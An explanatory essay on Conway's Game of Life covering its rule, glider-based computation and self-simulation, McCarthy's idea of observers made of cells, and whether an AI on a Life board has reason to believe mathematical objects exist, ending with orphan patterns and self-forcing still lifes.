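# Can agents inside a deterministic world infer abstract mathematical structures?

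## Conway's Game of Life and what an observer inside it would be

Conway's Game of Life, or Life for short, is an unbounded grid of square cells, each live or dead. At each step, all the cells update together according to one fixed rule. The mathematician John Horton Conway devised it at the University of Cambridge, and Martin Gardner introduced it to the public in 1970 in his *Scientific American* column. Gardner later reprinted and extended the column in a book, beginning with the chapter *The Game of Life, Part I*. Life is known for producing very complicated behaviour from a very simple rule, and some of its patterns work as computers.

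Those computers have made Life a thought experiment in philosophy. If a pattern of cells can compute, perhaps one could also observe its surroundings, form theories and do mathematics. Everything it did, including its proofs, would follow from the rule and the starting pattern. This raises the question of what such an observer could know about the world it is made of, and about numbers and sets, which are not patterns of cells.

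### The rule and some common patterns

Every cell has eight neighbours, four that share an edge with it and four that touch it only at a corner. Time passes in ticks, and at each tick:

- a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live;
- a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live;
- every other cell is dead at the next tick.

All cells update at once. The initial state is the pattern of live and dead cells at time zero, and the rule doesn't restrict it. The board is the grid together with its whole history. Life is a cellular automaton. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* lists what these systems have in common: a lattice of cells, a finite number of states for each cell, a fixed function that gives each cell's next state, and no action at a distance.

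The best-known moving pattern in Life is the glider, which has five live cells. Here it is over four ticks, with # for a live cell and a dot for a dead one:

```
 t = 0     t = 1     t = 2     t = 3     t = 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
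```

At the first tick, the top cell and the left end of the row of three die because each has only one live neighbour. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours and survive. Two dead cells have exactly three live neighbours and come alive: the one above the left end of the row and the one below its middle. The dead cell in the centre of the shape has five live neighbours and stays dead. Each later tick also kills two cells and adds two. After two ticks the shape is a mirror image of the original, and after four it is the original shape again, one cell lower and one to the right. The glider is a shape that the rule keeps re-creating a little further along, without any cell moving.

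A cell's next state depends only on its immediate neighbourhood, so no influence can cross the board faster than one cell per tick. Conway called this limit the speed of light, and a glider travels at a quarter of it.

Other patterns stay where they are. A still life is a pattern that the rule leaves unchanged. The simplest is the block, a two-by-two square. It stays the same because each of its cells has three live neighbours and survives, and no dead cell around it has more than two. A row of three live cells flips between horizontal and vertical for ever. The eater, a still life of seven cells, destroys a glider that runs into it and then returns to its original shape.

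The state at one tick determines the state at the next, but the future can still be hard to predict. The R pentomino, a five-cell pattern, emits six gliders and takes 1,103 ticks to settle down, which people learned by running it. The current state does not always determine the previous one. An empty board, for example, could have come from another empty board or from one with a single live cell. Some finite patterns, called orphans, have no possible predecessor and can occur only in the initial state. Gardner reports that Roger Banks found the first orphan in Life in 1971, in a rectangle of 9 by 33 cells, after a very large computer search.

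### How gliders make a computer

Conway at first conjectured that no finite pattern could grow without limit, and offered a prize for a proof or disproof. In November 1970 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won it when one of its members, William Gosper, found the glider gun, a pattern that sends out a new glider every 30 ticks. This steady stream can carry a message if a glider arriving at the expected moment represents a 1 and a gap represents a 0.

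Collisions then do the logic. Two gliders that meet in the right way both vanish. Suppose that a stream carrying the bits *a* crosses a stream carrying the bits *b*. What is left of the *a* stream has a glider exactly where *a* had one and *b* had none, which is the logical operation "*a* and not *b*". Every other operation follows from this one:

- NOT *b*: let *a* be the unbroken stream from a gun.
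- *a* AND *b*: cross *a* with the stream for NOT *b*.
- *a* OR *b*: take NOT *a* AND NOT *b*, and negate the result.

Building such gates takes more care than working out their logic. Nicholas Carlini, who built them with the aim of assembling a microprocessor, had to thin his streams to one glider every 60 ticks and make every gate a multiple of 30 cells wide so that gliders from different guns would stay in step. His NOT gate uses three streams. The first heads for the exit, and the second is aimed to destroy the first. When there is no input, the third stream destroys the second, so the first gets out. An input signal thins the third stream, which lets gliders from the second through to block the exit. He also needed parts that an ordinary circuit board doesn't, such as a gate that only turns a stream through a right angle. Each gate is 270 by 270 cells, and his circuit for adding one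 pair of binary digits uses thirteen gates, or nearly a million cells.

A computer consists of gates, wires and memory. By early 1971 Gosper and Conway had each shown that Life can imitate a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer with unlimited memory. Life's unbounded grid has room for that memory. A universal Turing machine can run any program that any computer can run, so for every program there is an initial state of Life that runs it, however slowly. Combined with Turing's results, this also means that no general method can determine in advance whether an arbitrary Life pattern will eventually settle down.

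### Life inside Life

Life can simulate itself. Hobbyists had built patterns that do this, and Myreen and Carneiro (2025) proved in *GOL in GOL in HOL* that such a pattern works. They wrote the proof in HOL4, a program that accepts a proof only when every step follows from the rules of logic.

The building block is a "mega-cell", a square of 3,150 by 3,150 ordinary cells that stands in for a single simulated cell. A small loop of circuitry inside it, the latch, stores one bit that records whether the simulated cell is live. Wires carry this bit to the eight neighbouring mega-cells and bring back theirs. Adders count the live neighbours, and gates use the rule to compute the cell's next state. A train of spaceships (moving patterns somewhat larger than gliders) circles the edge of the mega-cell as a clock, timed to reach the latch just after the calculation finishes. One simulated tick takes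 60 × 586 = 35,160 real ticks.

The final theorem holds for every initial state *S* and every number of ticks *n*:

step*ⁿ*(*S*) = read(step*ᵐ*(build(*S*))), where *m* = 35,160 × *n*

Here "step" applies the rule of Life once, "build" replaces every cell of *S* with a mega-cell whose latch matches that cell's state, and "read" inspects one particular cell in each mega-cell. So running *S* for *n* ticks gives the same result as building the giant version, running it for 35,160*n* ticks and reading it. Part of the proof checks all 512 combinations of live and dead states for a cell and its eight neighbours, and the circuit's formula agrees with the rule in every case.

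The theorem covers only one computation, so it does not establish that Life can run every program. Myreen and Carneiro leave a machine-checked link between Life and the standard models of computation to future work, and universality still rests on the older constructions. The simulating board is also infinite even when the simulated pattern is tiny, because dead cells need mega-cells too. An observer made of mega-cells would live under Life's rule at its own scale, but each mega-cell would be a pattern on a much finer board that follows the same rule. That finer board would be the observer's substrate, meaning the lowest level of its world, out of which observers are made.

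### An observer made of cells

John McCarthy is the first person known to have asked what an observer inside Life could know about its world. In *A Programme for Meta-Epistemology* (1979), he asked which programs, running on computers made of Life cells, would formulate and confirm the hypothesis that the basic physics of their world is Life.

McCarthy asked about an invented world because we know everything about it, so whether a program has discovered the truth is a definite question, which it often is not in our own universe. McCarthy (1988), in *Meta-Epistemology in Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence*, later defined a "life-world physicist" as a configuration of cells programmed to find out the physics of its world. He admitted that he had hoped to prove theorems about such creatures before publishing but had none.

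An inside observer is a pattern that senses, remembers and computes. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) defines an embedded agent as three finite regions of cells and two functions. The regions hold the agent's inputs, internal state and outputs. One function computes the next internal state from the current input and internal state, which covers memory and learning. The other computes the output from the same two things. The rule of the board carries out both functions, and the agent has no other machinery. The size of the internal region limits how much the agent can remember and compute, and since that region is finite and the board is infinite, the world always exceeds those limits.

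In *Gedanken Experiments with Life World Physicists*, McCarthy (1983) says that it is easy to give an observer in Life hands, because a glider gun that it can switch on and off will do. Giving it eyes is harder because the only signals in Life are gliders and similar moving patterns, which tend to destroy whatever they hit. McCarthy compared this to a world where people can communicate only by machine gun. Random debris would probably destroy the observer too. He considered surrounding it with a shield, an active pattern that continually signals its own condition, but he did not know whether a shield could survive in arbitrary surroundings. If none can, observers could live only on unusually orderly boards. Humans cannot live at the centre of a star either, so he did not think this limit ruled out observers in Life.

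Some writers require less of an observer. *Reality and super-reality* (2021) describes a universal Turing machine in Life as a structure "aware" of its environment. It places this awareness in the pattern's whole history on the board, so the awareness does not begin when someone starts the program. But computation alone is a weak reason to call something aware. McCarthy pointed out that a Life computer with no connection to its surroundings, and no information supplied beforehand, can never discover anything about them.

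Nobody has built an observer inside Life. Lewandowski and colleagues use Life to show that worlds of the kind they define exist, and say they are not proposing to program an agent in it. In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Alex Flint (2021) asked whether someone who sets only a small region of the initial state could steer the board to a chosen result, and treated an AI made of cells as a hypothetical way to do this. Conway thought nobody would need to build an observer, because it was probable that intelligent, self-reproducing animals would evolve on a large enough random board, given enough time. Gardner preferred the word "possible". Life's universality supports Gardner's wording, because it guarantees that a pattern can run the observer's program, but not that the pattern would survive its surroundings or arise by chance.

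### Three questions about the observer

Whether the observer could find the rule of its world depends on what its sensors detect, what experiments it can run, and what hypotheses it can frame. McCarthy thought it might well fail to find it.

In one sense, the observer could do mathematics that describes nothing in its world, because Life can run a program that derives theorems from the axioms of set theory. Some of these theorems are about uncountable sets, which are infinite sets whose members can't all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The cells and ticks of a Life board can be numbered this way, so these theorems describe no collection of them. It remains disputed why an observer would take up such mathematics and what, if anything, its theorems would be about.

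Whether an observer in Life can discover the world's rule and whether it can do mathematics are separate questions. In a note to a mathematics mailing list, *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility*, McCarthy (2004) observed that physicists in Life could reach the end of their physics by conjecturing that their world is one particular cellular automaton, while their mathematics could be the same as ours and would have no end. Conversely, a sealed computer in Life could prove theorems forever without learning anything about the rule. In *The "Life" cellular automaton*, McCarthy (1975) had already described a computer that receives the rule and the initial state from outside, so it doesn't need to discover either, though it runs too slowly ever to predict its own future.

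The remaining question is whether the existence of mathematical objects would explain or predict anything the observer sees. Platonism is the view that such objects exist independently of minds and physical things. Nominalism is the view that they do not exist, even if it is useful to talk as if they did. An observer could know its world's rule perfectly and prove theorems about infinite sets without settling which view is right.

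Determinism is the claim that the state of things at one time leaves only one possible future. Causal closure is the claim that a world's earlier states and its rule fix every event in it, with no contribution from anything else. If a technician paused a Life simulation every thousandth tick and switched on one cell, following a strict timetable, determinism would hold because the board and the timetable together would allow only one future. Causal closure would fail, because something outside the board would affect what happens on it. Both claims are true of Life as Conway defined it, since nothing outside the board intervenes. *Emergence Explained* accordingly treats Life as a trivial physical universe. The same rule determines what happens whether one describes the board in terms of cells, gliders, guns or computers.

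People want a theory to explain as well as predict. To predict is to state correctly what will be observed, and to explain is to answer why. Someone who has watched many gliders can predict that the next one will be back in its original shape after 400 ticks without knowing the rule or being able to explain why this happens. Most platonists agree that numbers have no location and cause nothing, so closure may seem to leave mathematical objects no role on the board. The forum post *A Philosophical Tautology* argues in this way that nothing beyond the physical can add predictive power to a knowledge of physics, but that conclusion does not cover explanation.

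A pattern that Gardner describes, following Conway, makes the difference harder to dismiss. It searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, for positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and an exponent *n* greater than 2 such that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. If it finds one, it fades away. In 1994 Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed a proof that there is none, so the pattern will run for ever. A simulation can predict from the rule and the initial state alone that the pattern will still be there at any particular tick. To explain why it never stops, though, a mathematician would cite the theorem. Some philosophers would count that as the real explanation, while others would call it a summary of what the rule was going to do anyway. A nominalist can also cite the theorem without believing that numbers exist.

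## The view that no mathematics outside the board can explain anything on it

The Fermat pattern raises the question of whether anything mathematical can explain what the cells already determine. *A Philosophical Tautology* argues that nothing that exists apart from the physical world can do so. The discussion below the post includes an argument for this view that uses the example of an AI living on a Life board.

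As the board evolves, this AI discovers Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and derives 2 + 2 = 4. It puts two apple-like objects into a bag that already holds two, and finds four. Later it notices how deep mathematics is and how closely its branches connect, and comes to think that mathematics is unreasonably effective, as the physicist Eugene Wigner said of our own world. The AI might then try to explain this by supposing that a mathematical universe of numbers and sets exists independently of the board.

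The author's objection is that the rule and the initial state fix the derivation, the four apples, the match between them and the AI's amazement at it. As numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. The rule and the initial state fix everything that happens on the board, including everything the AI observes, thinks and does.
2. They fix the same history whether the board sits inside a model of set theory (a collection of objects that satisfies the axioms for sets) or is the only thing in existence.
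3. So the AI observes the same things in both cases.
4. If the existence of something changes nothing about what an agent observes, it neither predicts nor explains any of the agent's observations.
5. So a mathematical universe neither predicts nor explains anything the AI observes.
6. An agent should not believe in things for which it has no evidence.
7. So the AI should not believe in a mathematical universe.

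The author exempts explanations of the rule and the initial state themselves. For everything else, the author thinks the argument carries over easily from Life to physics, because scientists have repeatedly found that the small parts of a thing determine what the whole does.

The apples are the easiest case for this view. *Does 2 + 3 = 5?* points out that "any two things combined with any three other things make five things" is a truth of logic, which nominalists can accept without believing in the number five. The same goes for two apples and two more. The AI also relies on the fact that apples last in its world. Gliders can destroy each other, so an AI that put one glider and then another in its bag could find the bag empty. Addition predicts what is in the bag only because the rule preserves some patterns, such as blocks that stay apart.

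### Mathematics as description

The author does not ask anyone to give up any mathematics. *Mathematics as Physics*, an earlier post, explains how all of it could be kept. Nobody can fill a bag with infinitely many apples, but one can write a program that returns "true" for every odd number, given enough time and memory. The program is a physical thing that shares many properties with the infinite set of odd numbers.

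The real numbers work in a similar way, although no program can list them. Any non-empty collection of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound, so a mathematician who has described such a collection may name its least upper bound and go on reasoning. The fractions don't permit this step, because the fractions whose square is less than 2 have upper bounds, but no fraction is the least of them. The description of the reals exists in a brain or on paper, and it is useful whether or not the reals themselves exist. The author compares this with talk about a number larger than the number of particles in the known universe, which hardly anyone objects to.

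*Mathematics as Physics* also proposes a reason why mathematics turns up everywhere. The simplest observation has a yes-or-no answer. Observers combine such answers with "and" and "not", and set theory adds only the relation "is an element of" and the phrase "for all". An observer therefore finds mathematics everywhere because its own way of combining observations is mathematical. This is a fair account of why elementary logic applies everywhere, but it doesn't show why a particular advanced theory should fit a particular phenomenon, which is what people usually mean when they call mathematics unreasonably effective.

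The author also does not claim that anyone can carry out the reduction to cells. In the Life example, the author says that it would not matter if translating statements about the AI into statements about the board were uncomputable. But elsewhere in the discussion, the author says that someone with unlimited time and memory must be able to break a proper explanation down into physics. These remarks conflict, because an uncomputable translation would be impossible even with unlimited time and memory. The argument depends only on the first remark, since step 1 is about what fixes the AI's behaviour, not whether anyone could work it out.

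One critic complained that brains encode wrong mathematics too, so pointing to the encoding does not explain what makes true mathematics true. The author answered that the world exposes mistakes, since an AI that derived 2 + 2 = 3 would be shocked to find four apples in the bag. The critic replied that this test works only for mathematics with physical applications and can't settle the axiom of choice, which says that it is always possible to pick one member from each set in a collection of non-empty sets. The author answered that nothing settles it, because set theory is consistent with either the axiom or its negation.

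A better reply draws on Stephen Yablo's idea, discussed by Plebani (2018) in *The indispensability argument and the nature of mathematical objects*, that numbers are "preconceived" objects, whose features follow from how people characterise them. Nobody could deduce Napoleon's blood type from the concept of Napoleon, but the description of the whole numbers already implies that there are infinitely many primes, so that is the right answer whether or not one believes in numbers. Donaldson (2020), in *David Armstrong on the Metaphysics of Mathematics*, tentatively suggests that physical things make mathematical truths true, without insisting that mathematical objects are part of the physical world. That is close to the author's reduction, but a platonist could accept it.

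### Benacerraf's problem and Field's programme

The author's argument resembles several in academic philosophy, the best known of which concerns knowledge. Platonists believe in mathematical objects that are abstract and therefore cause nothing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* explains. In *Mathematical Truth* (1973), Paul Benacerraf asked how anybody could know about such objects. If "there is a prime number between 5 and 10" means what it appears to mean, it is about objects, just as a sentence about cities is. But we know about cities because they affect us, directly or through other people, and numbers do not affect anyone.

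In Life, every line of the AI's proofs is an arrangement of cells produced by earlier arrangements. The AI would print the same theorems about sets, with the same confidence, even if no sets existed outside the board. If sets do exist there, it is hard to see how the theorems could be right about them except by luck.

Some platonists reply that every mathematical object that could exist does exist. On this view, which Mark Balaguer developed, any consistent theory is true of some objects, so the AI only has to avoid contradicting itself. It then doesn't need luck, but its success depends on its consistency and not on any contact with the objects. Even committed platonists can be uneasy about believing in causally irrelevant objects. *Why are (some) Platonists so insouciant?* (2011) quotes Peter van Inwagen, who admits to this unease and would like to be a nominalist but sees no way to be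 one.

The usual objection to nominalism comes from science. W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that we have the same reason to believe in numbers as in electrons, since our best theories use both. *Can nonexistent mathematical objects make a difference?* (Cuconato, 2024) gives Mark Colyvan's version of this "indispensability argument", which says that we should believe in all and only the things indispensable to our best scientific theories, and that mathematical objects are among them.

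Hartry Field set out to show that mathematical objects are dispensable to science. In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), he rewrote Newton's theory of gravity in terms of relations between points and regions of space-time, without referring to numbers. He still had to explain why physicists can safely use mathematics that he considered false. For Field, mathematics need not be true to be good (Hale and Wright 1994, *A Reductio ad Surdum*), but good mathematics is conservative. Wright and Hale (1992), in *Nominalism and the Contingency of Abstract Objects*, give his definition. Let *N* be any body of statements about concrete things only, and *A* another such statement. A mathematical theory *S* is conservative if *A* follows from *N* and *S* together only when it already follows from *N* alone. Such a theory can shorten proofs about the concrete world, but it can't yield conclusions that were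 unavailable without it.

Life's rule is far easier to rewrite than Newton's theory. It appears to mention numbers, because a dead cell comes alive when it has exactly three live neighbours. Take a dead cell *c*, and let L(*x*) mean that *x* is a live neighbour of *c*. Then *c* comes alive exactly when:

∃*x* ∃*y* ∃*z* [ L(*x*) ∧ L(*y*) ∧ L(*z*) ∧ *x* ≠ *y* ∧ *y* ≠ *z* ∧ *x* ≠ *z* ∧ ∀*w* ( L(*w*) → *w* = *x* ∨ *w* = *y* ∨ *w* = *z* ) ]

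In words, *c* has distinct live neighbours *x*, *y* and *z*, and no others. The formula refers only to cells, and the same method works for the rest of the rule. Field needed a book to do this for Newton's theory because masses and distances vary continuously, and philosophers still dispute whether his method can handle quantum mechanics.

### Does whatever fixes an event also explain it?

The argument depends mostly on step 4, that what makes no difference explains nothing. Several commenters rejected this step. One pointed out that the discovery that brains consist of neurons did not explain consciousness, and asked whether "maps to" means the same as "explained by". The author agreed that we may not yet have an explanation of consciousness, but expected any explanation that relies on something other than the parts of the brain to be wrong, because those parts determine everything the brain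 does and nothing else could have had an effect.

That reply depends on the assumption that whatever explains an event must affect it. Commenters also raised cases in which a proof predicts a computer's output without acting on the computer, and some philosophers have based a rival account of explanation on such cases. But step 4 has a problem even with ordinary causes on the board. Suppose two eaters sit one behind the other in the path of a glider heading for the AI's sensor. The first eater destroys the glider, but the second would have done so if the first had been absent, so the sensor registers nothing either way. The first eater therefore makes no difference to what the AI observes, even though it is the reason no glider arrived.

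The author could repair the premise by saying that an explanation must cite something that either makes a difference to the observation or helps to cause it. The first eater passes this test because it acts on the glider. Numbers act on nothing, so they could pass only by making a difference without causing anything. Plebani argues that mathematical objects' lack of causal powers doesn't show that they make no difference to the concrete world, because one thing can depend on another without being caused by it. For example, the set whose only member is Socrates depends on Socrates, but he does not cause it. This example doesn't help a platonist much, because the abstract thing depends on the concrete one, and a mathematical explanation of what happens on the board would need events there to depend on mathematical objects.

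### Can one suppose a world without mathematics?

Steps 2 and 3 compare a board with a mathematical universe around it and a board without one. Philosophers call this comparison the "makes no difference" argument. Cuconato quotes a 1992 version, in which mathematical objects cause nothing, so their existence makes no difference to how concrete things are arranged. The argument usually rests on the conditional that if there were no mathematical objects, the physical world would be just the same.

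Many platonists would refuse to suppose that there are no numbers, because they think numbers exist necessarily. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, developed by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, any counterfactual that starts from an impossibility is true. "If there were no numbers, the board would be the same" would then be true, but so would "if there were no numbers, the board would be different", and neither would be informative. According to *Mathematical Skepticism* (Baker 2008), the "makes no difference" argument became possible when platonists began to argue from indispensability and stopped assuming that mathematical objects exist necessarily.

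Alan Baker had criticised the argument in *Does the Existence of Mathematical Objects Make a Difference?* (2003). He pointed out that causing nothing is not the same as making no difference, and he also attacked the conditional. If science cannot do without mathematics, then supposing that there are no mathematical objects means supposing that something in our laws is missing. Baker treated the conditional like a "counterlegal", a claim about what would happen if a law of nature failed, and concluded that it has no truth value.

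Kim (2009), in *Counterlegals and the ‘Makes No Difference’ Argument*, rejects that conclusion and objects that Baker's theory of counterlegals doesn't fit the way scientists work. Life supports this objection. If the rule killed every live cell with three live neighbours, a block would vanish at the next tick, because each of its four cells has three. This supposition breaks the law of the board, but we can still work out definitely what would happen.

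The answer is definite because the question specifies what to change and leaves the rest alone. *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley 2017) stresses that anyone judging a conditional of this kind must always specify what they are holding fixed. *A Philosophical Tautology* holds the rule and the initial state fixed and removes the mathematics, so the board stays the same. A platonist has to ask whether one can remove the mathematics and keep the rule. For Life one can, because the rule can be stated in terms of cells alone.

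For our own world the answer is less clear. "Heavy duty platonism", which Plebani contrasts with Yablo's view, holds that physical quantities are relations between physical things and numbers. On this view, a chair has a mass of 8 kilograms because it stands in a certain relation to the number 8, and no more basic fact about the chair explains its mass. A world without numbers could not contain the same chair with the same mass. Most philosophers find this hard to believe, and Plebani thinks that neither side has a convincing argument. But the view hardly applies to Life, where a cell is live or dead and has no mass, charge or temperature. Life is therefore an unusually favourable case for the author, which casts doubt on the claim that the argument extends easily to physics.

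Baker suspected that the whole dispute comes from a picture of two separate worlds, one physical and one mathematical. The Life example relies on this picture, since the reader has to imagine the board first with a surrounding model of set theory and then without it. Someone who rejects the picture will not accept that these are two different situations.

The AI can avoid some of these difficulties by asking about evidence. It doesn't need to know whether a world without numbers is possible, as long as it is unsure whether there are any. Let M be the hypothesis that there is a mathematical universe, R the rule, I the initial state and O everything the AI observes. Since R and I fix O:

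P(O | M, R, I) = P(O | not-M, R, I) = 1

So if an AI knows the rule and the initial state, its observations don't change the odds on M. This is the most defensible form of steps 2 and 3. It concerns only evidence, not whether the existence of mathematical objects could explain something the AI already knows.

Raley (2008), in *Jobless Objects*, sorts "makes no difference" arguments into four versions and concludes that platonists have some reply to three of them. She thinks they cannot answer the remaining version, that mathematical objects make no difference to how we form our beliefs. On a Life board, forming a belief consists of changes in cells, so this version applies directly to the AI.

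### Is the rule itself abstract?

Step 1 gives a large role to the rule, which is not a cell. In mathematical terms the rule is a function, the kind of thing nominalists don't believe in. One commenter similarly objected to the author's starting point, saying that the belief that everything consists of small physical parts is not itself a small physical part.

One defence is to treat the rule as a description. *Natural Laws Are Descriptions, not Rules* recommends this for laws of nature in general. When the behaviour of many objects has a compact mathematical description, we call that description a law. In Life, this means that only the board and its history exist, and the rule summarises that history. The objection then no longer applies, because a summary can be accurate without existing outside the board. But one can no longer say that the rule makes the cells do anything. "The rule and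 the initial state fix the history" then means only that no other history with that beginning fits the description.

The other option is that the rule governs the cells, meaning that they behave as they do because of it. Then something not made of cells helps to explain everything on the board, which this view seems to rule out. The exemption for explanations of why the laws are as they are doesn't apply, because here the rule helps to explain the cells' behavior.

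Neither option commits the author to numbers or functions. "Every dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive" is a claim about all cells, and one can believe it without believing that the rule is a further object, just as one can believe that all swans have feathers without believing in a separate "feather law". The author does have to accept that an explanation "by the cells" always includes a general truth about cells, as well as the state of particular ones. The objection therefore shows that the small parts are never a complete explanation by themselves, though it does not bring back a mathematical universe.

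### From no evidence to disbelief

A mathematical universe might exist even if it explains nothing on the board. In the discussion of *A Philosophical Tautology*, the author said that we can't have evidence for non-physical things, but that Occam's razor, the principle that one should not assume more than one needs, is evidence against them. A commenter replied that the simplest adequate explanation might not be physical. The author first answered that every explanation has to include physics, so removing anything extra always leaves a simpler theory. In later edits, the author withdrew this as a general claim and allowed one exception, where something non-physical helps to predict the universe's initial conditions. The author also granted that other measures of simplicity, such as the length of the shortest description that contains all our observations, might give a different result.

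Field had defended disbelief in a similar way. In a passage that Wright and Hale quote, he compares mathematical objects to undetectable little green people living inside electrons. We have no direct evidence against these people either, but he thinks it would be too cautious to remain agnostic about such an "idle" hypothesis.

Wright and Hale reply that the negation of an idle hypothesis is idle too. The AI observes the same things whether or not there is a mathematical universe, so its absence explains those observations no better than its presence. If idleness were enough reason to disbelieve a hypothesis, the AI would have to disbelieve both that a mathematical universe exists and that it doesn't. They conclude that consistency requires agnosticism, unless the nominalist has a reason other than idleness to deny that numbers exist.

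Wright and Hale also press Field on why there are no numbers. He holds that arithmetic is consistent, and he understands consistency as a kind of possibility, so he seems committed to saying that numbers might have existed but happen not to. Normally we can ask why something that might have been true isn't, but here nobody can imagine what the reason would be. Field answered that he meant only that logic does not rule numbers out. Wright and Hale respond that logic alone doesn't rule out a vixen that weighs more than eighty pounds, or a male vixen, and in both cases it makes sense to ask why there are none. A biologist could explain the first, and the second follows from the meaning of "vixen". They ask Field to show why the same question should be illegitimate for numbers.

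The author's argument needs "something besides idleness", and Occam's razor supplies it by affecting the odds the AI assigns before it sees any evidence. The AI's observations don't change the odds of a mathematical universe, so its conclusion depends on those starting odds. If the AI judges simplicity by how many things a theory says exist, the theory that only the board exists is simpler, and the AI has a reason to disbelieve in the mathematical universe. A platonist who thinks that numbers exist necessarily will reject this comparison, because on that view a theory without numbers was never a possible alternative.

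## The view that mathematical facts explain without causing

*A Philosophical Tautology* assumes that a thing can help us predict events only if it influences them. A commenter on the post offered a counterexample. A computer takes a whole number *N*, calculates *N*(*N* + 1) and prints whether the result is even or odd. It always prints "even", because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. A second computer that never interacts with the first can find and check this proof, and anyone who reads the proof can then predict what the first computer will print. The commenter added that nobody even needs to build the first computer, since *N*(*N* + 1) is even either way.

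Suppose the two machines sit a billion cells apart in Life and each finishes in fewer than a billion ticks. Nothing crosses the board faster than one cell per tick, so neither machine can have affected the other, yet the proof is right about the output. An observer still needs ordinary evidence that the distant machine multiplies *N* by *N* + 1, but can then infer that the output is even without further contact with the machine.

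The post's author replied that the physical world happens to be ordered so that this kind of reasoning works. That may be mysterious, but the author thought that positing mathematics would only replace the question of why physics is ordered this way with the same question about mathematics. The author also compared reasoning to an experiment, in which a brain builds a description with the properties an absent thing would have if it existed. This plausibly explains how a physical proof can be informative about a computer that nobody has built. But the experiment doesn't influence the computer either, so the original assumption is false as it stands. The author can still defend the narrower claim that the observer's prediction comes from the proof, which is a pattern of cells, and not from the existence of numbers.

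Some philosophers go further than the commenter and hold that mathematical facts explain certain physical events without causing them. They can accept causal closure, but they deny that it requires every good explanation to describe causes.

### A proof that some patterns can never form

Orphans are a stronger case than the parity machine because the theorem about them covers every possible board. Before Life existed, Edward Moore had proved by a counting argument that a wide class of cellular automata have orphans. Alvy Ray Smith noticed very early that the theorem applies to Life, according to *Cultivating the Garden of Eden* (Beer, 2022).

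Replacing a 5 by 5 block whose only live cell is at its centre with an empty block never changes the board at the next tick. The live cell has no live neighbours, so it would have died anyway. Each of the eight cells around it has at most one live neighbour, so it stays dead either way. Cells further out are not neighbours of the centre, so the replacement doesn't affect them.

Now take a square of 5*n* by 5*n* cells, divided into *n*² of these blocks. The cells along its edge have neighbours outside it, so it determines the next state only of the square inside that edge, which measures 5*n* − 2 cells on a side. There are two numbers to compare:

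- A block can have 2²⁵ patterns, but the one with the lone live cell adds nothing that the empty one doesn't already provide. The large square can therefore produce at most (2²⁵ − 1)^(*n*²) different results.
- The smaller square has 2^((5*n* − 2)²) possible patterns.

If the first number is smaller than the second, there are not enough results to go round, and at least one pattern of the smaller square is an orphan. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns this condition into:

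(25 − 4.3 × 10⁻⁸) *n*² < 25*n*² − 20*n* + 4

The 20*n* term comes from the cells lost along the edge and grows with the perimeter. The 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ *n*² term comes from the redundant block and grows with the area, so it eventually exceeds the first. This happens when *n* reaches about 465 million, so there is an orphan in a square about 2.3 billion cells on a side. If *n* is twice as large, fewer than one pattern in 2^18,000,000,000 has a predecessor, so almost every arrangement of cells at that scale can occur only in the initial state.

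The proof does not identify an orphan, but computer searches have found many. LifeWiki's *Garden of Eden* gives the smallest known bounding rectangle as 8 by 12 cells, for a pattern with 57 live cells that Steven Eker found in 2016, and reports that searches have ruled out any orphan that fits in a 7-by-7 square. Beer points out that an *n*-by-*n* pattern has 2^((*n* + 2)²) candidate predecessors, because its edge cells depend on cells one step outside it. For Eker's rectangle, that is 2¹⁴⁰ candidates, or about 10⁴². Researchers now usually search with SAT solvers, programs that try to satisfy many yes-or-no constraints at once and can show that this is impossible without trying every combination.

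An observer that knows the rule and Eker's result can predict, without knowing the initial state, that this pattern will never form anywhere on its board. Simulating the board couldn't establish this, because a simulation covers only finitely many cells and ticks.

The observer can also test the prediction by trying to build the pattern with gliders. Esolang's *Game of Life* reports that by 2022 hobbyists had shown that fifteen gliders, varied only in their starting positions, are enough for a universal constructor. Yet no arrangement of gliders will produce Eker's pattern. The observer could trace the collisions in each attempt and find where every cell went wrong, but this would explain the failures only one at a time, whereas the theorem explains why no attempt could have succeeded.

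### Patterns that reveal the past

An orphan tells an observer that no earlier tick produced it. Some patterns tell an observer more than this about the past. Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, studied patterns that force their own presence at the tick before. One of them starts from this block of 6 by 6 cells:

```
. . # # . #
. . # . # #
# # . . . .
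. # . # # .
# . . # # .
# # . . . .
```

The block, repeated in every direction, forms a stable pattern called kynnös (Finnish for "that which is tilled"). This infinite pattern's only predecessor is itself. An observer could inspect only a finite piece of it, so it matters whether a piece can have a similar property.

Salo and Törmä used a SAT solver to find one. They took a finite patch of kynnös and asked for any predecessor. Then they asked for a second predecessor that differed from the first somewhere, and kept track of the cells on which the two agreed. They kept asking for predecessors that differed somewhere on the remaining cells until there were none. Every predecessor of the patch must contain the cells that were left. They then cut the patch down to these forced cells and repeated the procedure until the patch stopped shrinking.

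The remaining patch was a rectangle of 22 by 28 cells with eight cells missing from each corner. If this patch is on the board at one tick, it must have been in the same place at every earlier tick, back to tick zero. The smallest finite still life containing the patch has 306 live cells. This settled one version of Conway's question of whether a still life could have only itself as a predecessor, ignoring debris some distance away.

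An observer that meets such a patch can infer that it was part of the initial state and that nothing on the board built it. A glider can destroy the patch, and nothing can then rebuild it. Salo and Törmä also describe closed rings of kynnös. No information can cross a ring at least 22 cells thick without permanently destroying part of it. Gliders can break such a ring, so it would be a poor version of the shield that McCarthy wanted for his observers. But an observer that finds one intact knows that nothing has entered or left the space inside since its world began.

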